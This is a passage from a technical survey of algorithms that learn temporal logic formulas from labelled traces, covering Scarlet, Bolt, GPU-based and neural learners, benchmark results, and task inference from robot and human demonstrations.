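and joins the five formulas with the highest scores with every other formula, once by ∧ and once by ∨. It adds the combinations that improve the score to its collection and repeats the process. G ¬w classifies three of the four traces correctly and has size 3, so it scores 1.10. F(o ∧ F X c) classifies two correctly, has size 6 and scores 0.58. Their conjunction scores only 0.96, less than G ¬w alone, but Scarlet accepts it because it first checks whether a combination separates the sample.

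The conjunction has size 10, but X X X X o has size 5 and also separates the traces, because only the positive trace has an o at step 5. This smaller formula is a directed formula with one requirement, so Scarlet generates it in its first round. Both faster and exact searches can therefore return a formula that relies on an accident of timing.

### What Scarlet guarantees

Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from F, X, ∧ and ∨ is equivalent to a Boolean combination of directed formulas. For example, F p ∧ F q inside another F becomes F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p). The resulting formula can be much longer, since five events can occur in 120 orders. The corresponding result holds for formulas with G in place of F. Scarlet cannot express until or nest F and G inside each other, so it never returns G(p → F q), which means that q follows every p.

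Any formula that Scarlet outputs is proven to separate the sample. Scarlet is also proven to find a separating formula whenever one exists without nested F and G, but the proof assumes that the greedy step considers all formulas. In practice the step considers only the best five, so it can stop without a solution. Raha and colleagues also tried decision trees for this step. These always lead to a solution, but the formulas were far too large to be useful as explanations.

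Neither theorem guarantees a minimal result. Bathie and colleagues describe Scarlet's final output as minimal within the directed fragment. That is plausible for single directed formulas, which Scarlet enumerates systematically, but less so for Boolean combinations, because the greedy step doesn't check all of them.

Scarlet is an anytime algorithm that outputs the first separating formula it finds and then searches only for smaller ones. In one experiment, it finished on 243 samples, and on those it found its final formula after an average of 10.8 seconds and stopped after an average of 25.2. For the task of visiting five places in any order, it found the original formula in 0.7 seconds but was still searching for a smaller one when the 15-minute limit expired.

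Scarlet takes longer to learn a formula for visiting places in a prescribed order than one for visiting them in any order. The formula for any order is a conjunction of directed formulas with one requirement each, such as F a1 ∧ F a2. A prescribed order needs a single directed formula with as many requirements as there are places, and Scarlet reaches it only after going through the shorter ones. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of places.

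### Divide and conquer

The GPU learner of Valizadeh and colleagues splits a sample that is too large for its memory. If it divides the positive traces into P1 and P2, it looks for a formula φ1 that separates P1 from the negative traces N and a formula φ2 that separates P2 from N. The disjunction φ1 ∨ φ2 then holds on every positive trace and fails on every negative one. If the learner divides N instead, each formula holds on every positive trace and fails on its own half of N, so φ1 ∧ φ2 separates the sample.

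If one half is still too difficult, the learner splits it again. In the worst case, it ends up with single pairs of one positive and one negative trace. For any two different traces, full LTL has a formula that separates them, so the method can fail only if the same trace has both labels or if the learner runs out of resources on a single pair.

The joined formula can be larger than necessary even if the formula for each half is minimal. Let k be the size of the smallest formula for the whole sample. This formula also separates each half, so neither half needs a formula larger than k, and the joined formula has size at most 2k + 1. The earlier sample, with the positive trace 0123 and the negative traces 01 and 02, shows that the joined formula can reach this bound. The smallest formula is F 3, so k = 2, but a learner that handles the negative traces separately may return F 2 ∧ F 1, which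 has size 5.

After d rounds of splitting, the formula has at most 2^d · (k + 1) − 1 nodes, which is 87 for k = 10 and three rounds. If the learner has to split 64 positive and 64 negative traces into single pairs, it joins 4,096 formulas, and the result is the catalogue formula.

Bathie and colleagues reduce this growth by solving the halves one after the other. Before starting on the second half, the learner removes all traces that the first formula already classifies correctly. In the example, if it happens to choose F 3 for the first half, the second half needs no work, but if it chooses F 2, the second half stays as it was.

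### Boolean Set Cover

Bathie and colleagues' learner, Bolt, first enumerates all LTLf formulas up to size 8, using the bit tables described in the previous section. If one of them separates the sample, Bolt returns a minimal formula. Otherwise, it combines the formulas it already has using only ∧ and ∨. Finding the smallest such combination is the Boolean Set Cover problem.

Suppose that, after an enumeration that stopped much earlier, only the first four formulas in this table are available:

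| Formula | dcdd (P) | dabd (P) | dbda (P) | dada (N) | dbdd (N) | dddd (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F a ∧ F b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F c ∨ (F a ∧ F b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four formulas separates the sample. F a and F b hold on the same two positive traces, but no negative trace satisfies both, so their conjunction rejects all the negative traces. A disjunction with F c adds the missing positive trace. The resulting formula, F c ∨ (F a ∧ F b), has size 8.

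Some combination of the available formulas separates the positive traces from the negative ones exactly when, for every positive trace p and every negative trace n, some available formula holds on p and fails on n. This condition is quick to check. It is necessary because if every available formula that holds on p also holds on n, the same is true of every formula built from them with ∧ and ∨. Without F b, for example, the pair dabd and dada would fail the test, because F a and X a hold on both traces and F c holds on neither.

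Conversely, suppose every pair passes the test. For each positive trace, the conjunction of all available formulas that hold on it is true on that trace and false on every negative trace, because at least one of its parts fails on each negative trace. Joining these conjunctions by ∨ gives a solution. The test takes time proportional to the number of pairs times the number of available formulas.

Finding the *smallest* combination is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the solution just described uses each available formula at most once per positive trace, so a smallest solution is short enough to serve as a certificate. For hardness, Bathie and colleagues point to set cover, the problem of choosing as few of the given sets as possible that together contain every element. Each element becomes a positive trace, each set becomes a formula of size 1 that holds on its elements, and there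 are no negative traces. ∧ is then unnecessary, because replacing it with ∨ only makes a formula true on more traces. The smallest combination therefore uses ∨ to join the formulas for the sets in a smallest cover, and a cover of k sets gives size 2k − 1.

Choosing which formulas to combine is the same difficulty that arises in the hitting set reductions. Bolt separates this choice from the temporal operators and solves it approximately.

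### How Bolt shrinks and searches the cover problem

Bolt adds no more temporal operators after the switch, so it needs each formula's truth value only at the first step. For a 64-step trace, it stores one bit per formula instead of 64, and it can merge formulas whose first bits agree. Over 780 test tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average, ranging from 1.1 to 48 on individual tasks.

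Bolt also discards *dominated* formulas. One formula dominates another if it is no larger and correctly classifies every trace that the other one does. In the table, F a dominates X a because both have size 2 and F a correctly classifies the same three traces as well as dbda. In any combination built with ∧ and ∨, F a can replace X a without causing a new error. The replacement can only change a part's value to true on positive traces or to false on negative ones, and the value of the whole combination can only change in the same direction.

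Comparing every formula with every other takes quadratic time, which is too slow for millions of formulas. A substantially faster exact method would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture about how slow SAT algorithms must be. Bolt therefore compares each formula only with the few most accurate ones of each size up to its own. Using three per size shrank the remaining set by another factor of 3.5 on average, and using fifty raised this to 6.6. This may leave some dominated formulas in the set, but it never removes an undominated one.

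Bolt then builds combinations in order of size and keeps only the 100 of each size that classify the most traces correctly, a technique called *beam search*. In the example, three combinations of size 5 classify five of the six traces correctly: F a ∧ F b, F c ∨ F a and F c ∨ F b. If the search keeps all three, it finds the solution of size 8. If it kept only F c ∨ F a at this size, it would miss that solution and arrive at

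((F c ∨ F a) ∧ F b) ∨ F c

which has size 11. If Bolt has found nothing by size 70, it turns to divide and conquer. For a single remaining pair of traces, it picks the smallest available formula that separates them.

With this fallback and enough time, Bolt finds a solution whenever the enumerated formulas pass the pair test. They may fail the test even though a separating LTLf formula exists. Suppose the only positive trace consists of eleven a's and the only negative trace consists of ten. A formula of size 11, ten X's followed by a, separates them. No formula of size 8 or less does, because it has too few X's to distinguish the two lengths, and combining such formulas with ∧ and ∨ doesn't separate the traces either.

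The switch at size 8 also affects which tasks Bolt can solve with a compact formula. A subword formula with ten events has size 29, but those of size at most 8 contain at most three events. Bolt would have to describe the order in overlapping pieces, such as "1, 2, 3 in order" and "3, 4, 5 in order". Five pieces cover ten events, and their conjunction has size 41. This conjunction is also weaker than the original formula if events can repeat. For example, the trace 345123 satisfies both of the pieces above, but it does not contain 1 to 5 in order.

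Bathie and colleagues chose the switching point by experiment. When Bolt switched later, it spent more time on enumeration and timed out more often. When it switched earlier, it solved about as many tasks but took longer and returned much larger formulas.

### Neural networks that turn into formulas

Unlike the methods described so far, neural learners generally don't guarantee that any formula they return classifies the sample correctly, because training a network can leave some errors.

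Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, designed a network, NeuralLTLf, whose units imitate temporal operators. Each unit reads a trace from the last step to the first. At every step it computes a weighted sum of its inputs at that step, its inputs at the next step and its own output at the next step. With suitable weights, this computes φ U ψ. The output at step t is 1 if

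φ(t) + 2ψ(t) + output(t + 1) − 1.5 ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. If ψ holds, the sum is at least 0.5. If it doesn't, the sum reaches 0.5 only when φ holds now and the until formula holds at the next step, which is the short rule for until from the SAT encodings. Other weights give X, F, G and the Boolean connectives, and stacked layers of units correspond to nested operators.

During training, the learner replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve so that small changes to the weights have a measurable effect. The curve becomes steeper as training progresses. Afterwards, the learner restores the threshold, writes out a truth table for each unit and converts the tables into a formula. A unit with n inputs needs a table with 2^(2n+1) rows, so the first version of the formula is large, with an average size of about 3.3 million in the experiments. A logic minimiser reduced this to 650, and a simplifier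 for temporal logic to 17.

Walke and colleagues tested the method on random formulas of size 2 to 15 over three propositions, without the next operator X. Each sample had 500 positive and 500 negative traces of 15 steps, and each learner had five minutes. All the learners found shortcuts when the traces were purely random, so the researchers took part of every sample from a set of traces that determines the smallest automaton for the target formula.

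Camacho and McIlraith's SAT learner timed out on most targets larger than size 3. With 1% of the labels flipped, it timed out on all of them, while the neural learner was hardly affected. But a MaxSAT version of the SAT learner, which Walke and colleagues built for comparison, was only slightly less accurate than the neural learner, even though it never returned a formula larger than size 3. For one target of size 8, the neural learner recovered the exact formula, while the MaxSAT learner returned the single proposition b, which classified 91% of the traces correctly. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the specification.

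Converting the networks into formulas reduced accuracy by about 1% on average. It could also produce unreadable formulas. For the target a ∨ G ¬c, one network yielded a formula that classified every trace correctly but contained more than a dozen occurrences of propositions. The learner trains three networks of different sizes, discards formulas larger than size 25, and returns the most accurate of the rest, choosing the smallest if there is a tie.

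In *Bridging LTLf Inference to GNN Inference for Learning LTLf Formulae*, Luo, Liang and colleagues use a graph neural network, in which connected points exchange information. Each step of a trace is a point that passes truth values to the step before it. They prove that, for every LTLf formula, some choice of weights makes the network evaluate it exactly, but training may end with other weights. They add penalties that push the weights towards values that can be read as operators, but the formula they extract can still behave differently from the network.

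*End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding* (Wan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) builds the semantics of LTLf more closely into the network and reports up to 7% better accuracy. According to Neider and Roy, constraints on the weights make it possible to extract a formula reliably, but their survey lists no guarantee for either learner. A formula that matches the network misclassifies the same traces in the sample as the network does.

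### Models that write formulas

The networks above are trained from scratch for each sample. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis, 2024) instead trains a model once, on random formulas paired with traces that satisfy them. Given a new trace, the model writes a formula one symbol at a time, as a language model writes text. The paper compares a transformer of the kind used for translation, a transformer based on the language model Llama, and Mamba, an architecture that does not use the transformer's attention mechanism.

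The models write operators before their arguments, so a U b becomes Uab. This makes malformed formulas easy to rule out, because the program only has to prevent the model from stopping while an argument is missing and from continuing once the formula is complete.

İsık and colleagues use a separate program to check whether the trace satisfies the formula. They report that their models produce correct formulas using a fraction of the computation of combinatorial search. The task is easier than separating a sample because the model receives one positive trace and no negative ones, so the formula "true" would always be correct. They therefore also measure how specific each formula is to its trace.

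The same kind of check could turn an unreliable model into a learner that makes no errors on the sample. A program could request many candidate formulas from a model trained on traces or on general text, quickly test each against all positive and negative traces, and return the smallest one that passes. If none passed, a separating formula might still exist, and even one that passed could be much larger than the minimum.

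## How far the learners scale on benchmarks

A benchmark task for an LTL learner usually starts from a known formula. A program generates traces that satisfy it and traces that violate it, and the learner receives only the labelled traces. The learner solves the task if it returns a separating formula within the time limit, even if that formula differs from the original.

### Early comparisons

The SAT learner of Neider and Gavran often timed out on samples of more than 2,000 traces, although each trace had only ten steps. Raha and colleagues later compared it with Scarlet and SySLite, a learner that enumerates formulas. They generated 256 samples from eight common formulas, each sample with 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 steps, and allowed 15 minutes per sample. They disabled the until operator in the other two tools because Scarlet cannot use it. The SAT learner timed out on 85 samples,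 SySLite on 36 and Scarlet on 13.

All three tools finished on 170 samples, and every formula they returned for these had size 7 or less. Scarlet's formula was as small as the others' on 150 of the samples and larger on the other 20.

In a scaling test, a robot had to visit three places, either in any order or in a prescribed one. The formula for each task has size 8. With traces of ten steps, Scarlet handled up to 50,000 traces when any order was allowed, but it failed with 6,000 or more when the order was prescribed. Its running time grew quadratically with trace length, and it timed out on the prescribed order with 200 traces of 50 steps.

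The GPU learner of Valizadeh and colleagues was on average at least 46 times as fast as Scarlet on Scarlet's own benchmarks, and in a separate test it handled samples over 2,000 times as large. Valizadeh and colleagues considered the existing benchmarks too easy because GPU startup took much of the measured time. In January 2025, before Bolt appeared, Neider and Roy called the GPU method perhaps the most scalable of all.

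### The 2025 suite

Bathie and colleagues tested Bolt on a new suite of 15,595 tasks in ten families, which covers all the public benchmarks they knew of. Traces have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and a typical task has 5, 20 or 100 positive traces and the same number of negative ones. For most families, a script turns the formula into an automaton and samples accepting runs as positive traces and rejecting runs as negative ones.

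With a limit of 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 14,374 tasks (92%) and Scarlet 11,468 (74%).

| Family | What the formulas describe | Tasks | Scarlet | Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | common specification patterns | 81 | 74 | 81 |
| Ordered sequences | a0 U (a1 U (a2 …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subwords | events in a given order, with gaps | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 |
| Subsets | F a0 ∧ F a1 ∧ F a2 … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
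| Hamming | one trace against altered copies of it | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| Single counter | increments of a counter | 46 | 17 | 22 |
| Double counter | increments of two counters | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Nim | the game of Nim | 63 | 23 | 22 |
| Random conjunctions | several formulas joined by ∧ | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
| Random Boolean combinations | patterns such as F(p ∧ X(q ∧ X r)), joined at random | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 |

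Random conjunctions make up more than half of the suite, and both tools solve them easily. If every benchmark family counted equally, Bolt's success rate would fall from 92% to 73% and Scarlet's from 74% to 52%.

Bolt was more than 100 times as fast as Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was at least as small in 98% of cases. Some of the speed probably comes from the programming language, since Bathie and colleagues wrote Bolt in Rust and Scarlet is in Python. But their timing favored Scarlet, because they counted only the time until it output its last formula, and it usually keeps searching for much longer.

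The family results imply that Scarlet solved at least 223 tasks on which Bolt failed. Bolt solved 2,906 more tasks than Scarlet in total, so it must have solved at least 3,129 on which Scarlet failed. Bathie and colleagues mistakenly give 2,906 as the number of tasks that Bolt solved and Scarlet did not.

Nearly all of those 223 tasks are subset tasks. Scarlet generates formulas such as F a0 at the start and then only has to join them. Bolt first enumerates all formulas up to size 8, and a formula of that size can contain four propositions, so doubling the number of propositions can multiply the number of candidates by 16. This is probably why Bolt runs out of time. The GPU learner also enumerates, but in parallel, and it solved 1,174 of the 1,200 subset tasks it could accept.

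The formulas behind the ordered sequences consist of nested untils. Scarlet has no until operator, so it has to find a substitute. The formulas it found were on average 1.7 times as large as the smallest found by any tool. On subwords, Scarlet could express the original formula, but it has to go through the shorter sequences first, and it solved fewer than half of the tasks.

### Why Hamming tasks and counters are hard

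A Hamming task has one positive trace, and every negative trace is a copy of it with a few bits changed, where each bit records whether one proposition holds at one step. For example, the positive trace might be abba and two of the negative traces aaba and abaa. The formula F b holds on all three, because each copy still contains one b. Small formulas are usually small because F and G summarise many steps at once, but here such a summary omits the only difference between the positive and negative traces.

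If the sample contains every copy of a trace with one bit changed, a separating formula that is true of the trace must be false of every copy, so it must depend on every bit. A short formula may still do this if the trace has a regular pattern, as G a does for a trace of a's. For an irregular trace, the formula tends to get longer as the trace does.

A learner can solve such a task without finding a general pattern. When Valizadeh and colleagues introduced this kind of benchmark, some of the formulas their learner returned were about 3.5 times as large as a formula that spells out the positive trace step by step.

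Counters are hard for a different reason. In a binary counter, a bit flips exactly when it receives a carry from the bit below. One part of this rule is that a carry turns a 1 into a 0:

G ¬(carry ∧ (bit ∧ X bit))

This formula has eight nodes, the largest size that Bolt enumerates. Fully describing one bit takes four such rules, one for each combination of carry and bit, and a counter has several bits.

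Bolt solved 22 of the 46 single-counter tasks, 7 of the 18 double-counter tasks and 22 of the 63 Nim tasks. Its average time on the solved double-counter and Nim tasks rounds to 0.00 seconds, so it must have found very small formulas, too small to describe a pair of counters or the rules of a game. On the remaining tasks, where the traces ruled out such small formulas, it found nothing within a minute.

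### Short and long traces

The GPU learner cannot accept traces of 64 steps, which excludes 4,557 tasks. On the other 11,038 it solved 10,948 and Bolt 10,259. Subtracting Bolt's results on these tasks from its results on the whole suite shows how it did on the long traces:

| Family | GPU learner, 16–32 steps | Bolt, 16–32 steps | Bolt, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 | 27 of 27 |
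| Ordered sequences | 1,440 of 1,440 | 1,440 of 1,440 | 720 of 720 |
| Subwords | 1,242 of 1,256 | 1,182 of 1,256 | no tasks |
| Subsets | 1,174 of 1,200 | 710 of 1,200 | 372 of 600 |
| Hamming | 308 of 320 | 284 of 320 | 20 of 180 |
| Single counter | 22 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 7 of 15 |
| Double counter | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Nim | 28 of 42 | 15 of 42 | 7 of 21 |
| Random conjunctions | 5,442 of 5,448 | 5,366 of 5,448 | 2,708 of 2,724 |
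| Random Boolean combinations | 1,226 of 1,235 | 1,188 of 1,235 | 252 of 264 |
| All | 10,948 of 11,038 | 10,259 of 11,038 | 4,115 of 4,557 |

As traces get longer, Bolt's success rate on Hamming tasks falls from 89% to 11%. In the other large families it hardly changes, and on subsets and random conjunctions it rises slightly. Longer traces in this range are therefore not much of an obstacle for Bolt unless the formula has to grow with them.

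The GPU learner solved at least as many of the shorter tasks as Bolt in every family, but the comparison is uneven because the GPU learner ran thousands of operations in parallel and Bolt used no parallelism. The GPU learner also needs about 0.75 seconds to start, so Bolt is much faster on easy tasks.

### Three different limits

A learner has different limits on the size at which it can guarantee a smallest formula, the size at which it can find any formula, and the length of the traces it can handle.

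Bolt guarantees the smallest formula only up to about size 8. Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt without Boolean Set Cover, which leaves only the enumeration. This version either found a minimal formula or timed out, and it solved fewer tasks than the full version. Joining small formulas therefore lets Bolt solve more tasks, with formulas that are only slightly larger on the whole, but it does not extend the range in which the formula is known to be the smallest.

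The formula size that learners can handle seems to have grown little. The tools that Raha and colleagues compared in 2021 finished only on samples with formulas up to size 7. In November 2026, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* reported average times of 8.8 seconds for enumeration and 22.4 seconds for a SAT-based method on targets of size 7. The sizes are not exactly comparable, because the SAT learner of 2018 counts distinct subformulas and the 2026 paper counts a negated proposition as one node.

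The size at which learners find *some* formula, not necessarily the smallest, has grown much more. According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet is unreliable above size 15, whereas Bolt searches for combinations up to size 70 before it starts to split the sample. But finding a large formula is not an achievement in itself, and the output of the splitting methods gets closer to the catalogue formula as the pieces of the sample get smaller.

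The longest traces in the suite have 64 steps, while Valizadeh and colleagues write that industrial traces often have millions. No benchmark described here has traces close to that length. Kouteili and colleagues found that formula complexity and the number of traces affected running time more than trace length did, but they tested only lengths from 4 to 8.

### What the benchmarks cannot show

Most of the formulas and traces are synthetic. Some formulas come from collections of real specifications, but a program still generates their traces. A random violation can differ from correct behaviour in many irrelevant ways, whereas a failed run in a real robot's log may differ from a successful one by a single mistake. The Hamming tasks resemble such logs more closely than the other families do, and they are among the hardest.

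Small samples are easy to separate by accident, through differences irrelevant to the task. Suppose ten propositions are irrelevant and each holds independently at any step with probability 1/2. With five positive and five negative traces, there is a 1 in 512 chance that a given proposition at a given step has one value in all the positive traces and the other in all the negative ones. Traces of 16 steps have 160 pairs of proposition and step, so the chance that at least one pair separates the sample is about 27%. With 64 steps, it is about 71%. With 20 positive and 20 negative traces, such accidents almost disappear, although more complicated formulas can still fit by chance.

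Raha and colleagues noticed a related problem in earlier benchmarks, which drew random traces and then labelled them. The resulting samples often had separating formulas much smaller than the original. They therefore introduced the method of sampling from an automaton, which the 2025 suite also uses. It generates samples much faster, but it is not clear that it prevents shortcuts. On their new samples the exact learners returned formulas of average size 3.07, compared with 3.84 on an older set generated the naive way. (These averages leave out samples on which a tool timed out, and the two sets contain different mixtures of formulas.)

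The suite's measure of formula size has a similar weakness. Bathie and colleagues divide each formula's size by that of the smallest one found in any of their runs, because nobody knows the true minimum for most of the harder tasks. The ratio can therefore be close to 1 even if every tool misses a much smaller formula. Bolt's average of 1.01 means that other runs rarely found a smaller formula. On the 64-step Hamming tasks, the GPU learner could not be used and Scarlet solved at most three, so Bolt's formulas were compared almost entirely with those from other runs of Bolt.

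The set of operators also affects formula size, as Bathie and colleagues point out. Their logic includes a "weak next", which also holds at the last step of a trace. A learner without it needs the formula ¬X¬p, which has four nodes instead of two. The GPU learner has fewer operators than Bolt, so Bathie and colleagues see little value in comparing the two tools' formula sizes, though they report the ratios.

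They also chose Bolt's settings by experimenting on 20% of the data, and the published totals cover the whole suite, including that 20%. This probably makes little difference because there were only three main settings to choose.

### Whether a learner finds the intended formula

The suite does not score whether a learner recovers the formula that generated the traces, so a learner could solve every task without recovering any of the original formulas. Kouteili and colleagues give the example of a developer looking for a rule such as G(a → F b), which means b eventually follows every a. A learner may instead return a ∨ ¬b, which separates the traces but depends only on the first step.

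Two evaluations from 2026 compare the learned formulas with the original ones. Fahim and colleagues report that their learner's formulas match the originals more closely than existing methods' formulas do on uncertain traces. The learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* identified all 36 target formulas, provided that it compared its current formula with every remaining candidate.

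This learner does not have to work with a fixed sample. It starts with ten labelled traces and keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits them. It then picks two of these formulas, constructs a trace on which they disagree and asks a teacher for the label. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

At one point, the learner's formula was G(pickup → F X deliver), which only requires a later delivery after each pickup. The two formulas differ on a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The teacher rejected this trace, which ruled out the weaker formula.

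Over 5,540 runs with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, the learner needed an average of 6.2 queries beyond the first ten traces, or 2.5 when it could query only traces that were possible in a given environment. So fewer than 20 traces can identify a small formula if the first ten rule out most of the alternatives and the learner chooses the other traces to distinguish between the remaining formulas. In the 2025 suite, even 200 traces may not include the ones that would rule out a shortcut.

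The experiments used a simulated teacher that knew the target formula. A human teacher would have to judge each trace and could make mistakes. The method also depends on the learner having enumerated the target, so time and memory limit it to small formulas, as they do other enumerators.

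## Inferring tasks from robot and human demonstrations

Household and factory tasks often have more steps than an exact learner can express in one formula. If a robot must reach r subgoals in a fixed order, the subword formula has size 3r − 1, so ten subgoals need 29 nodes. A single safety condition, such as ∧ G ¬spill, adds four more. Bolt's enumeration up to size 8 covers only three ordered subgoals. Bathie and colleagues consider Scarlet reliable up to size 15, which covers five.

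Researchers who infer tasks from demonstrations therefore rarely search every formula in the logic. Some use a language model to generate candidate formulas, while others fix a template, list the candidates in advance, or assume that the demonstrator works efficiently.

### Language models that propose the formula

The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes specifications that someone states from those that a program learns from examples. It notes that translating natural language into formulas has become popular as language models have improved. The two papers it cites as examples of learning LTL from demonstrations are older, from 2018 and 2022, and belong to lines of work described below.

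*STeP* (2026) takes the first route. It gives an instruction and a view of the scene to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), which writes one formula for the whole task. It prompts the model for safety conditions and an ordered sequence of goals, and a separate procedure then splits the formula into subtasks such as opening, picking and placing. *STeP* uses no demonstrations, so someone has to describe the task in words.

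Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, start from a video of the task instead. They use signal temporal logic (STL), which applies operators such as F and G to measured quantities like distances and gives each operator a time limit. A vision-language model first lists the events in the video and their order. For manipulation tasks it may use only 11 predicates, such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal", and it has to report a missing concept instead of inventing a predicate for it. In a second step, the model turns this list into a collection of formulas without seeing the video again. For a task in which a robot pushes a cube to a target, it wrote seven formulas. One of them, without its time limits, is

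F(toward_goal ∧ F(at_goal ∧ F static))

This is a subword formula of size 8. It means that the cube moves towards the goal, reaches it and comes to rest.

The model leaves all numbers in the formulas open, and a program fits these distances and time limits to 70% of a set of successful robot trajectories. The program then tests each formula on the other 30% and discards any that fail on more than about a tenth of them. This filter can remove a formula that is too strict but not one that is too weak, because the trajectories include no failures, so even the formula "true" would pass. All seven formulas passed in the cube task.

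Atasever and colleagues evaluated the formulas indirectly, by using them as rewards to train simulated robots on four manipulation tasks. They did not search for a smallest formula or check that the formulas capture the task. With these rewards, the robots reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of episodes and were still there at the end in 67.0%. The corresponding figures were 81.5% and 59.5% with the benchmark's hand-written rewards, and 65.0% and 42.3% with rewards that a language model wrote directly as program code.

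One of the four tasks is to stand a peg upright. The benchmark counts this as a success even if the robot is still holding the peg, but the formulas from the video also required the robot to let go. The robot stood the peg up in 59% of episodes, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues trace this to the fitted threshold for "upright", which allowed a tilt of up to 15.9°, although the peg tips over at 11.8°.

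Language can also narrow a conventional search. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the learner can ask its teacher for a hint in addition to labels. For the robot that must deliver each object before it picks up the next, the teacher's hint was that a delivery must follow every pickup. The learner searched the formulas consistent with this hint first and needed 16 labelled traces instead of 20. Across all experiments, correct hints saved at most 16% of the queries. The learner still found the target after a wrong hint if it used the hint only to rank candidates. The teacher was a program, so these experiments don't show how good real users' hints would be.

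### A template for setting the table

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extend a method they first published in 2018. Six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and the meal determined which pieces they had to place. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl.

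The method considers only formulas that join clauses of three kinds with ∧:

- G safe: a condition always holds. Here, no wrist is too close to the centrepiece.
- needed → F placed: a piece that the meal requires is eventually in position.
- needed_a → (¬placed_b U placed_a): if the meal requires piece a, nobody places piece b before it.

The correct formula for this task has one clause of the first kind, eight of the second and three of the third, because the template also spells out that the large plate comes before the bowl. In full, it has 63 nodes and 17 propositions. No exact learner described above can search all formulas of that size, but with the template a learner only has to choose the clauses. In one version, the allowed orders divide the pieces into separate chains, each in a fixed sequence. Eight pieces can be divided this way in 394,353 ways, so the template allows about 200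 million formulas.

Shah and colleagues look for the most probable formula rather than the smallest. A formula with n clauses receives a factor of 2ⁿ for each demonstration that satisfies it and a heavy penalty for each one that does not. Adding a clause that holds in all 71 demonstrations therefore multiplies this part of the score by 2⁷¹. Without this factor, "true" would explain the demonstrations as well as the correct formula does, because all of them are successful. When they tried a score without the factor on a simulated task, simple and uninformative formulas gained probability. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a follow-up to the 2018 version, uses the same template and also favours formulas with more clauses.

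The method searches for high-scoring formulas with a random walk through the template that spends more time at more probable formulas. It draws 10,000 samples, so it visits at most one in every 20,000 formulas in the template. This limits the running time but does not guarantee that the walk finds the best formula.

With separate chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. A second version, which arranges the pieces in trees, added rules that the task did not require. Its best formula from all 71 demonstrations required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had done this in 67 of them, but the other four were also acceptable.

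Shah and colleagues also simulated an agent that visits four or five places and avoids threats. Inference took 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. They compared their method with TempLogIn, which must evaluate all shorter formulas before longer ones. TempLogIn took 33 minutes to find three-clause formulas, which missed the intended behaviour. With five or ten clauses, it did not finish within 24 hours.

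The template makes the problem easier than these running times suggest. For the table, there are only 65 possible clauses: one about the centrepiece, eight about placing a piece and 56 about the order of two pieces. If every demonstration is successful and error-free, a program can check each clause separately and keep those that hold in all the demonstrations. This gives the most specific formula that can be built from these clauses, without any search. If there were also failed demonstrations, finding the *fewest* clauses that rule them all out would again be a hitting set problem.

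The 2021 version does accept failed examples. Shah and colleagues used it on simulated air-combat exercises with up to 36 aircraft, in which a mission commander judged whether each objective had been met. They report that the learned formulas' predictions agreed well with the commander's judgements. They could not compare the learned formulas with the correct ones, because nobody had written those down.

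### A fixed list of candidate rules

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) lists all candidate specifications before the search begins. In its example, a robot moves across a grid of coloured tiles. The robot is told in advance to reach a yellow charging tile and avoid red lava tiles. Five demonstrations are supposed to teach it one more rule, that if it has stepped in blue water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

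A small grammar over the four colours gives 930 candidate rules, which use operators that look back in time. H φ means that φ has held at every step so far, P φ means that φ has held at some step so far, and φ S ψ means that φ has held ever since ψ last held.

A rule's score depends on how much more often the demonstrations satisfy it than random moves would. Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy two rules. If random moves satisfy the first with probability 1/2, five random runs would all satisfy it with probability 1/32. If random moves satisfy the second with probability 1/10, the chance that all five runs satisfy it is 1 in 100,000, so the second rule is a much better explanation. A rule that always holds scores zero because random moves satisfy it as often as the demonstrations do.

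The expensive step is to compute how often random moves satisfy a rule, which takes about 0.4 seconds per rule. Implications between rules make many of these computations unnecessary. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, random moves satisfy the stronger rule at most as often. The stronger rule therefore scores at least as well, and the program can skip the weaker one. It computed the probability for only 172 of the 930 rules and finished in 95 seconds. (This does not include working out which rules imply which, but that has to be done only once for a given set of propositions.) The program returned the intended rule:

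H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

The rule has size 10, and combining it with the robot's existing specification gives a specification of size 17. Learning one rule at a time meant the search only had to reach size 10 instead of 17.

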